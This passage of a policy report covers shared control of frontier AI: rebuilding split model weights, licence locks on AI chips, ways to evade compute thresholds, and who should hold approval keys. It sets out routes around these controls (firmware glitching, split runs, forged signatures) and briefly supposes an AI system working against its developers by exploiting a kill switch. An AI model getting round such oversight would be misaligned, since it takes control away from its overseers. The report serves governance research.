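Here C(α) is the number of steps the original training took to achieve a share α of its total improvement, and C′(α) is the number of steps retraining takes to reach the same performance. If the original model needed 100,000 steps and Bob can restore it in 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. A value of 0 means the missing part offers no protection, and a value of 1 means Bob saves no steps compared with training from scratch.

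### How much protection splitting gives

To estimate the hardness, the researchers trained five systems, reset one layer of each at a time, and measured how much computation recovery took. They assumed that the attacker had all the training data, or the game in which the system had learned. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection. A3C and Rainbow play Atari video games, and IMPALA acts in the three-dimensional worlds of DeepMind Lab. The last three learn by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving scores.

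The table gives the lowest median cost that the researchers found for each layer, as a range from the easiest layer to the hardest.

| System | Task | Recovering full performance | Recovering half the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | Atari | 0.11–0.66 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, stored experience erased | Atari | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
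| Rainbow, stored experience kept | Atari | 0.39–0.52 | 0.25–0.34 |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

An attacker could fully restore either image classifier in less than half the steps of its original training. Partial restoration took far fewer. For ResNet50, recovering half the improvement took at most 9% of the steps that the original training needed to reach that level. Each figure compares the steps used in retraining with those the original training needed to reach the same level, so IMPALA's range for half the improvement can extend above its range for full performance.

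The game-playing systems were often harder to restore. They learn by acting, so they have to play reasonably well to gather useful experience, and removing a layer takes away that ability. Rainbow stores its recent experience, and for an attacker with those records, the difficulty of restoring its first layer would fall from 0.71 to 0.52. Parties that split such a model would therefore need to protect the training records as well as the weights.

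The size of the missing part mattered surprisingly little. A3C's first layer contains 8,192 of its 1,267,200 parameters, or 0.6%, yet restoring it took 0.66. Restoring a later layer with more than a million parameters took 0.33, and restoring the small part that estimates future scores took 0.11. Parties holding the same number of weights would therefore not have equal power.

The experiments also cover only one side of a two-party split. Bob has every layer except the first, so his position resembles the attacker's in the tests. Alice has only one layer and would have to rebuild all the others, which could cost her nearly as much as training a new model. The split therefore restrains Alice far more than Bob. Cutting every layer into strips would probably not solve this, because Martic and colleagues expect a network to recover easily from losing a few parameters in every layer.

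These figures are upper limits on security, because the researchers tried only four retraining methods and a more efficient one would lower them. They retrained the whole model, trained only the missing layer, replaced that layer with a larger one, or gave it different random starting values. Retraining everything usually worked best. The researchers thought that much faster methods probably existed.

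A real attacker might also have more information than the tests allowed. During normal use, Bob sees the activations that Alice's layer produces. If he knows the matching inputs, he can train a substitute to reproduce those activations directly. He might also choose inputs that reveal her layer faster. Bob may therefore need Alice less as they continue to use the model together.

The tests used small models by today's standards, and AlexNet had only about 26 million parameters. Modern language models, like ResNet50, have connections that carry information past a layer. Martic and colleagues found that a network with such connections was easier to restore partially, which is a discouraging sign for splitting a language model. Even at a hardness of 0.4, restoring GPT-4 would have cost about $31 million, based on its reported training cost. That might deter a small company that had the other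 layers, but not a government or a large rival.

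## Can AI chips be made to refuse a training run that lacks several approvals?

Encrypting or splitting a model protects weights that already exist. A lock on the chips could act earlier, by blocking the training run. Sastry and colleagues suggested a "start switch" of this kind, speculatively and only for extreme cases. Chips would process a job only if every required party had signed it.

Several parties can easily sign a request jointly. It is harder to build a chip that reliably checks the signatures, matches them to the correct training run, and keeps doing both in a building that the chip's owner controls.

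### One run from request to expiry

The published designs leave gaps, but a full procedure could combine their parts. For example, a developer might want to use 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. With 50,000 chips that each manage 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the run would take about 58 days.

1. The developer describes the run: the chips, the program, the largest number of calculations it will use and the end date. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies this exact description.
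2. Each approver checks the description. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into "zero-knowledge" proofs, which could show that a statement about the run is true without revealing the trade secrets behind it.
3. Each approver signs the fingerprint with its own key.
4. The chips check the signatures against the approvers' public keys, which the manufacturer has stored in them. If all the signatures are valid, each chip adds a week's work to its allowance and the run starts.
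5. Before the week is over, the developer reports on progress and asks for another week.
6. If the approvers don't renew, the chips stop or slow down once the allowance runs out. The developer still has the half-trained model and can continue if the approvers change their minds. It could also move the model to chips without a lock, unless something prevents the weights from leaving.

Training runs of this size are rare enough for people to consider each one, as the kilogram's committee considered each opening of the vault. But the vault's key holders could watch the visitors and lock up afterward, whereas a training run lasts for weeks and its approvers depend on the chips to ensure that it matches the description they signed.

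### Why approval has to run out

The only reliable way to stop a training run remotely is to make the chips depend on an approval that expires unless someone renews it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that a stop signal sent when something goes wrong is unreliable, because the chips' owner controls what information reaches them and could block the signal.

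The US think tank CNAS (2024) sketched a security module that would block any high-performance chip that lacked up-to-date software or, where required, an up-to-date operating licence.

The simplest version, offline licensing, doesn't need an internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists its three parts: a licence, a meter, and a way to limit the chip when it has no valid licence. The meter can count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. These are easy to track and roughly indicate how much calculation the chip has done.

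In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the licence is a small signed file that gives the chip's identity, a count of clock cycles and a licence number. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a week's work takes about 900 trillion cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if its licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner can't load the same licence twice.

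Under a scheme described by RAND, a chip without a licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed rather than stop completely. The example run would then take almost 16 years, or need 100 times as many chips to finish on time. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features of its processors in a similar way.

Manufacturers could add offline licensing to some existing chips by changing their firmware, the built-in code that controls basic functions. This would be quick but not very secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker could replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check may wrongly succeed. An owner could also leave licensed chips idle and save up their cycles for a run nobody had approved.

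### Thousands of small locks

If a chip has only one lock, an attacker has to break only that lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" on each chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. A valid licence is a signature on that number, so an old licence won't work. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

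A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up around 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 is a tight budget once designers add defences against attackers who manipulate a chip's voltage or measure its power use to learn what it is doing. Such defences, which smart cards and payment terminals have needed, take up space. But even if each block were five times as large, ten thousand would occupy only 2.5% of the chip.

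In the example run, 50,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 500 million licences at every renewal. People could decide whether to renew, but each approver would need its own server to sign that many licences. A thief who controlled all of the servers could approve any run.

Petrie's basic block also can't distinguish one kind of work from another, because it checks only whether the chip has permission to operate. A developer with licences for answering customers' questions could use the same chips to train a new model. Petrie suggests that later versions might tie a licence to particular weights or an approved workload.

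### Recognising the run

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to solve that problem. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a second, simpler "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can monitor the data and instructions that pass in and out. A sealed enclosure protects the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

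The guarantee processors on different chips can exchange signed records to work out the total computation used to train a model. Otherwise, developers would have to report the amount themselves. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that claims to use 80% of a data centre for customers and 20% for training, when the whole site is being used for one training run.

When chips pass work back and forth, they can count the same calculations twice if each keeps only a single total. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The result has taken 3,000 calculations, but chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The chips therefore attach to their data a list of each chip's contribution. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that such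 chips normally exchange.

With this information, a guarantee processor could enforce a rule such as "no model may use more than 10²⁶ calculations without a licence". It could allow smaller jobs and halt a larger one unless every approver had signed for it.

Because AI methods change quickly, the guarantee processor must also accept changes to its rules, but it would do so only if enough participants had signed the new version. That could mean all of them or a large majority. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole rulebook might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might take fewer signatures.

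### Approving each run or approving the rules

Several parties could use guarantee processors to license individual runs, or they could agree once on rules for every chip and let the processors apply them. Under the second method, a run that follows the rules starts without anyone's permission.

General rules are quicker for developers and reveal less about their work. They also make it harder to single out a rival, because they apply to everyone. But they can cover only what a chip can check. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip can't detect whether someone is searching for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. A person who licenses a run can consider the developer's plans and record, and the results of an audit.

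Licensing each run is closer to what the kilogram committee did, since it had to pass a resolution before the BIPM's director could enter the vault. Agreeing on rules in advance is more like what the member states did in 1875, when they adopted the Regulations that governed every later opening. The kilogram's keepers needed both. Staff could use the working standards under general rules, and only access to the international prototype required a special decision. AI chips could likewise run ordinary jobs under general rules and require a licence only for the few largest.

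The committee decides by majority, whereas Sastry and colleagues propose that every party must sign. If three signatures replaced the three metal keys and no committee made the decision, each signatory would have to judge the merits of a training run, and they might disagree.

### When an approver doesn't answer

Weekly renewals give one absent approver many chances to hold up a run. If each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable, as in the earlier illustration, three required approvers can all respond 85.7% of the time. The example run needs nine weekly licences, so if each request is independent, the run has a 25% chance of finishing without an interruption. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance is about 99%.

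Longer licences would reduce the interruptions but also delay the effect of a refusal. If a licence covered the full 58 days, approvers who discovered a danger in the second week could do nothing until the run was over. Petrie recommends that a licence last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. If necessary, the parties could send licences by satellite or carry them to the site on a storage device.

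*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a partial answer for rules that apply to all chips. Every approver must sign a change to the rules, and each version expires after, say, three months. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one. A single state can block a change but can't shut down everyone else's chips by withholding its signature.

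This arrangement could apply to a training run too. All the approvers would have to agree before the run started, and a majority could keep it going. Once it had begun, no approver could stop it alone, but one approver's illness or failed server would no longer leave 50,000 chips idle.

Allowing extensions also creates the risk that, after all the approvers sign a stricter set of rules, a majority of them will secretly extend the old set for use in a hidden data centre. Chips that receive only the extension can't detect that stricter rules exist. One remedy would be to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers its approvals and can't issue two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

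Losing a key would be more serious than a late reply. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips could never receive another licence. If the rule required every approver, losing one party's key would have the same effect. The cryptographers who could not open their own election result had lost a single key under such a rule.

### How far along is the technology?

Ansari reviewed published proposals for controlling AI through hardware, sorted them into 20 mechanisms and rated how close each is to practical use.

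| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Data-centre inspections, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Near-term | It needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Requires research and development | It is plausible, but there is no working prototype | Counting calculations on the chip, hardware off-switches, guarantee processors |
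| Speculative | It is a concept with no clear way to build it | Joint signing of training runs |

In a review published in April 2026, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, giving some of them more than one rating because they come in easier and harder versions. Joint signing is the only one rated speculative in every version. Ansari found no prototype of it and left open how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one doesn't respond, and how much delay their approval would add.

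The rating is deliberately cautious. Where publications disagreed, Ansari chose the lower rating, and a review of published work can't cover secret projects. Some components are also more developed than the complete system. For example, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, although they were built for finding faults and an owner could tamper with them. Three of Ansari's four open questions are about the people and procedures around the keys, so better chips would not settle them.

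More recently, Nvidia has built a related control called Sentry. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026) reports that Sentry can isolate an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary. Sentry acts on agents that are already at work and doesn't make a training run wait for outside approval.

A weaker form of joint approval could begin sooner. Sastry and colleagues note that data-centre software could enforce rules like these without new chips, and that many cloud companies already run similar software. A cloud company could refuse to start a large job until several parties had signed their approval. This would restrain the company's customers but not its own administrators, who could change the software.

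### What US lawmakers want from chips

Congress has focused more on where chips are than on what they do. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to smuggling that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes as large and sophisticated. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill's central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is that exported chips have a mechanism for checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

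Location signals and periodic inspections are two ways to comply with the act. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming could move the evidence. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

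On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States would have to prove where its data-centre chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The company also promised a new national security team to assess its products and customers, Yildirim (2026) reports in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*.

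Tracking requires much less of a chip's owner than a remote switch would. The industry objected to tracking on grounds of feasibility, but a switch could also be misused. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could exploit a disabling mechanism to damage computing infrastructure. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a foreign power that kind of control.

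### Years of unlocked chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If the work began in January 2027, the locks would come to cover frontier training sometime between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing rapidly. If growth slowed, older chips would remain useful for longer.

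Adding the guarantee processor to an existing part, such as the card that connects a chip to the network, might shorten the wait to two to four years. But a processor added this way would be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one inside the chip.

Older chips would still exist after they fell behind. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports analysts' claims that smugglers have taken up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI chips to China. If they were all as fast as the chips in the example, 1.5 million would be enough for 30 runs of the same size at once. But they vary in speed and probably belong to many owners. Countries that can make advanced chips could also produce new ones without locks.

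Someone could make the locks faulty by altering them at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine one finished device in every thousand, taking some apart to compare the circuits with the design. If a batch contained 1,000 altered chips, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 50,000 altered chips, enough for the example run, inspectors would almost certainly pick one, although they would still have to recognise the alteration.

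### Ways around the threshold

A licensing rule needs a threshold, because nobody could approve every job on every chip. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers could avoid such a rule in several ways.

A developer might try to avoid needing approval by splitting a training run into smaller jobs. The training of BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations. In theory, its developers could have presented it as 58 jobs of 10²² each. If the chips pass on lists of their calculations, they can recognise the jobs as one run, even when they are on different continents. A developer might try to hide the earlier training by saving the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying all large, unexplained inputs by three months. Under a limit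 of 10²⁶ calculations, a developer that restarted repeatedly would then need more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

These defences work only on chips that have the locks. To control other chips, regulators must find the data centres that house them, which may become harder as developers learn to train across distant sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

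A developer can also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the calculations used in the original training. Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it. A lock on training runs would cover the large model's training if the company does that itself, even if it never releases the large model. But if the company distils somebody else's model, only the small run takes place on its chips.

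Some improvements require no training. A model can often solve harder problems if it does more calculation before it answers, or if its user asks many times and keeps the best result. Several smaller models can also work together as one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect them to perform worse than a single large model.

A start switch would therefore have to work alongside controls on the finished weights. FlexHEG could provide both. Its rules could require that a model trained above the threshold leave the chip only in encrypted form and run only on approved devices with certain safeguards. Each year, better methods also reduce the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability, so the participants would have to revise the threshold regularly.

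### When the signatures themselves fail

Petrie's main design builds the approvers' public keys permanently into the chip's circuits. A public key isn't secret, so an attacker learns nothing useful by reading it, and nobody can swap it after the chip leaves the factory. But this permanence is dangerous if the mathematics behind the signatures proves weak. An attacker who could forge signatures wouldn't need to steal a key or deceive a key holder, so if all the approvers used the same method, thirty of them would offer no more protection than one.

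The main design uses a signature method that experts have tested extensively, but Petrie warns that quantum computers, which could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers, might break the public-key methods in common use. Experts were still reviewing quantum-resistant alternatives in 2025. A government might also know of a weakness that it has kept secret. Petrie and Aarne add that AI could speed up progress in quantum computing, and so might help to break the locks meant to control it.

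If a signature check is part of a chip's circuits, the owner has to replace the chip to change the cryptography. A company can change cryptography in its software, just as a locksmith could change a lock on the kilogram vault without touching the kilogram inside. A check designed in 2027 might not reach data centres until 2030 and could then stay in use for five years. Its cryptography would have to hold until the mid-2030s against attackers with much better AI tools than they have now.

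Guarantee processors are easier to update, and Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers. But the processor also uses signatures to decide which updates to accept, so someone who could already forge them could install a false update. The approvers would therefore have to move every chip to a new signature method before anyone broke the old one.

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block on the same chip. Some would use different signature methods, including quantum-resistant ones. Others would share a secret key with the approver, and a few would use no cryptography.

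A block without cryptography might store 10,000 random bits, with the approver keeping a copy. To issue a licence, the approver must supply the bits at 50 positions that the block chooses at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half of the 10,000 bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That would take around 34 million attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt a second.

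For joint approval, each party would need its own secret bits in every block, and would have to guard a copy of them for as long as the chip was in use. A fault in any one kind of block could also stop legitimate work. But an attacker who broke one signature method would still have to get past the blocks that didn't use it.

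## Who would hold the keys, and what would they decide?

An unforgeable signature proves only that a key holder approved a request. The approval is worth little if the holder didn't understand the request or couldn't safely refuse it. The kilogram's key holders only had to open a vault about once a year. An AI developer makes many kinds of decisions about a model, ranging from those that can wait for weeks to those that must be made immediately.

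### Six decisions

The frequencies and delays in the table are rough estimates for one leading developer.

| Decision | How often | Tolerable delay | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | A few times a year | Weeks | Mostly, if it deletes the weights before anyone copies or uses them |
| Copying weights to a new site | Monthly | Days | Only if nobody has made another copy |
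| Changing a deployed model | Weekly | Days, or hours for a security repair | Usually, by restoring the previous version |
| Publishing weights | Once a year or never | Months | No |
| Answering users | Millions of times a day | Seconds | No, but one answer rarely does great harm |
| Emergency shutdown | Very rarely | Minutes | Yes, by restarting |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-week review by key holders would therefore be manageable, but a review lasting several months could cause a developer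 to lose its lead.

Publishing weights is the clearest case for requiring several approvals, because it is rare, can usually wait and can't be reversed. Requiring them is least practical for answers to users, since a panel that spent one minute on each answer could review only 480 in an eight-hour day. Key holders can instead approve the conditions of the everyday service once, such as who may use the model and with which safeguards, and let the developer's software apply them.

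A developer could make repairs and small adjustments to a deployed model alone, but would need approval to remove a safeguard or admit a new class of users. This would give it a reason to describe large changes as small ones, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the changes it made alone.

### Stopping with fewer keys

If a shutdown needed approval from three of five key holders, a model that was causing harm would keep running until the third could be reached. A mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken start, because the developer can restart the model or resume training from the last saved version. Stopping should therefore take fewer approvals than starting, and the developer should need nobody's permission to stop its own model.

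If stopping a model takes few keys, an attacker can also stop it more easily. If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised per year, as assumed earlier, an attacker has a 22.6% chance per year of controlling at least one of five keys, but only a 2.3% chance of controlling at least two. A time limit is a good compromise. One holder could pause a training run for a day and two could pause it for a week, while a longer stop would take a majority. For a model that hospitals depend on, the pause could switch customers to an earlier approved version instead of cutting them off.

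Aarne and Petrie describe the reverse arrangement for licences that keep chips working. Any one of several major states could sign a licence, so chips would shut down only if all of those states refused. This protects chip owners against a single hostile government, but it would also let one lenient state keep a dangerous run going. This arrangement makes more sense for chips that run essential services than for a single experimental training run.

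### Possible key holders

| Candidate | What it can know | Whom it answers to | Who can coerce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything about the model | Directors and shareholders | Its home government |
| Cloud provider | Which machines are busy, and for which customer | Its own shareholders | Its home government |
| Auditor | What the developer shows it | Whoever appoints and pays it | The developer, if it can end the contract |
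| National regulator | What the law lets it demand | Ministers, legislators and courts | Its own government |
| Foreign government | What the developer and its home state agree to share | Its own voters or rulers | More powerful states |
| International body | What its members let it inspect | Its member states | Its host state and main funders |

The developer knows the model best, but it is usually the party asking for approval. If its own signature counts towards a 3-of-5 threshold, it needs only two of the other four holders to agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to companies policing themselves, pointing out that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company was winning the race. Developers are also vulnerable to pressure. The US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance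 and autonomous weapons. RUSI notes that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse requests that are officially voluntary.

A cloud provider can cut the power within minutes, so it would be a useful keyholder for an emergency stop. But it is a poor judge of whether a model is dangerous, and it may compete with the model's developer. Google, for example, hosts Anthropic's Claude and develops its own Gemini models, so a veto would let it delay a rival.

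An auditor can have the right expertise, but if the developer hires it, it may lose the contract if it refuses to use its key. A public body could instead appoint the auditor for a single fixed term and pay it from a levy on developers. That would remove the most direct pressure, although the audit firm might still hope for other work from the developer.

Regulators can demand information that developers would prefer to withhold. The EU's AI Office can request documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts. A regulator is a weaker check on its own government, which may appoint the regulator's head and set its budget. RUSI reports that President Trump and other US officials have favoured taking ownership stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would profit from the training runs its regulator approved.

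A foreign government is better placed to refuse something the developer's home state wants. But it is also likely to know the least about the model, and it may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. An international body could employ its own experts and represent many states, but governments would have to create it and give it access to secret models. It would also depend on its host state, as the BIPM does.

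### Would rival governments take part?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether two rival states would keep an agreement on AI. Each compares the agreement, which has a value of 1, with secretly breaking it and trying to win the race. Breaking it pays if

W × (1 − c) × w > 1

Here W is the value of winning, c is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both states, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

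Rapid detection helps because the other state can resume the race at once, which keeps w close to 50%. The numbers are assumptions, and the model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe. Still, it shows that rivals can share control without trusting each other, as long as they fear the race and expect to catch a cheat early.

### Keys for nuclear weapons

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly so that no ally could fire one without Washington's consent. Sastry and colleagues took these locks as their precedent for a shared start switch. The codes come down a single chain of command. Two officers may have to act together to launch a missile, but both must obey a valid order, and a US president can give that order without anyone else's agreement.

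Like a company's two-employee rule, such a device can therefore stop a thief or a rogue officer, but not a reckless decision by the people in charge.

Britain's Thor missiles are a closer precedent for shared custody. Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 of these American missiles from bases in England. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer answered to his own government, so neither government could fire a missile alone.

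A launch under this arrangement took only about 15 minutes, so both countries kept officers at the bases around the clock. AI key holders could likewise station staff at a data centre if a decision might be urgent. But the two governments were close allies who expected to agree, and a missile, unlike model weights, can't be copied, so neither had to worry that the other had a second Thor that worked without the key.

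Britain had once held a key to American missiles, but it had none for the cruise missiles that arrived in 1983. Washington would have accepted a dual-key system only if Britain had bought the missiles. Margaret Thatcher's government declined and relied on an understanding that any use would be a joint decision. A British prime minister could object to a launch, but no British officer could physically prevent one. Allies that were promised consultation about an AI model but given no key would be in the same position.

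### One mistaken yes and one mistaken no

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examine what goes wrong when several well-meaning people can each take the same step alone. Each person estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, most will hold back, but it will still happen if one person overestimates its value badly enough. In one example, scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

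The philosophers recommend that people in this situation act less readily on their own judgement. Each person could discuss the step with the others, allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic member of the group, or defer to a vote or an institution. A rule requiring several keys imposes that restraint on people who wouldn't adopt it themselves.

Suppose five actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful act. If any of them may act alone, the chance that the act happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five must agree, it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

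The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. If each actor also wrongly opposes a good act 10% of the time, a unanimity rule blocks the good act in 41% of cases. Bostrom and his colleagues recognise this reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can spoil a worthwhile project.

| Approvals needed | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
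| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one request in ten is harmful, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 is worthwhile only if approving a harmful request does more than 81 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Going from 4-of-5 to unanimity is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 6,561. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic might meet even the higher figure, but sending a copy to a second well-guarded data centre probably wouldn't.

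These figures assume that the holders make mistakes independently. If all five believe the same misleading safety report 5% of the time, a harmful act goes ahead in about 5.8% of cases under a 3-of-5 rule, and still in 5% if all five must agree.

Keys at one company also can't remove the unilateralist's curse from a whole industry. Five developers with similar models can each decide to publish, so the 41% chance that at least one harmful model is published applies even if each developer has excellent locks. That chance would fall to about 4.2%, but only if every developer submitted the question to its own independent 3-of-5 panel.

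### The power of a veto

The main political objection to vetoes is that they concentrate power. A holder who can stop a billion-dollar training run can demand something in return for a signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that if chips lock down whenever the approvers can't agree on new rules, one approver could win excessive concessions by holding out. They also consider a state that secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then withholds approval for everyone else's.

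Vetoing one developer also helps its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Repeated vetoes that applied only to US developers could use up that lead.

Under majority voting, if a major state lacks enough votes to block a rule, the others could pass one that slows the chips or models it mainly uses. Powerful states would therefore probably insist on a veto before joining, even if a 3-of-5 rule worked better. Smaller states could share one vote as a bloc.

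Defenders of vetoes reply that without outside key holders, one company's managers already decide whether to impose a risk on everybody else, and nobody outside the company can stop them. Aarne and Petrie note that some people may consider it justified to require the consent of all the major parties when a technology could threaten humanity's survival.

They also suggest ways to limit the damage a veto can do. Research chips could require everyone's approval, while chips that serve customers keep running under basic permissions that nobody can withdraw. Small computations could always be exempt from control. A holder could then delay a new model but couldn't switch off a country's existing services to win an argument.

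The effect of unanimity also depends on what happens when the holders don't all agree. If every holder must approve a training run, the most cautious one decides, because a single refusal stops it. If every holder must approve a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks can block it and leave developers as free as before. A treaty that promised every state a veto without specifying what it covered could therefore be very strict or very lax.

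### What the signers have to see

To judge a training run, key holders have to see some of the developer's trade secrets, such as its choice of data. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of controlling AI through computing power. A foreign government might pass what it learns to a company in its own country, and an audit firm may also work for the developer's competitors.

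A developer can reduce the risk by letting people see its secrets but not take them away. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its proposals for legislation. These are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators like these could read the plans on the developer's premises and give the key holders a shorter report.

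The holders would then depend on the evaluators, and one deceived or dishonest team could mislead them all. Each holder should therefore be able to send its own inspector, at least for a random sample of requests. A developer may resist this. RUSI reports that AI companies have been reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

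Copying weights is simpler to approve than training. The holders need to know which model is moving, where it is going, who will have access there and how well the site can resist an attack, but not how the developer trained it. Weight transfers are therefore a better place to begin shared approval, even though training runs attract more attention.

### Who has authority in December 2026

Anthropic delayed training voluntarily, not in response to an order or security incident. The company chose the standard it wanted to meet and can end the delay when it likes. Earlier in the autumn, after another temporary slowdown, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case (Fortune, 2026).

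Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into better ones. A fixed wait like this doesn't need a key holder, but the company that made the rule can drop it.

Six companies have promised some outside scrutiny. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement signed at the White House in September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then.

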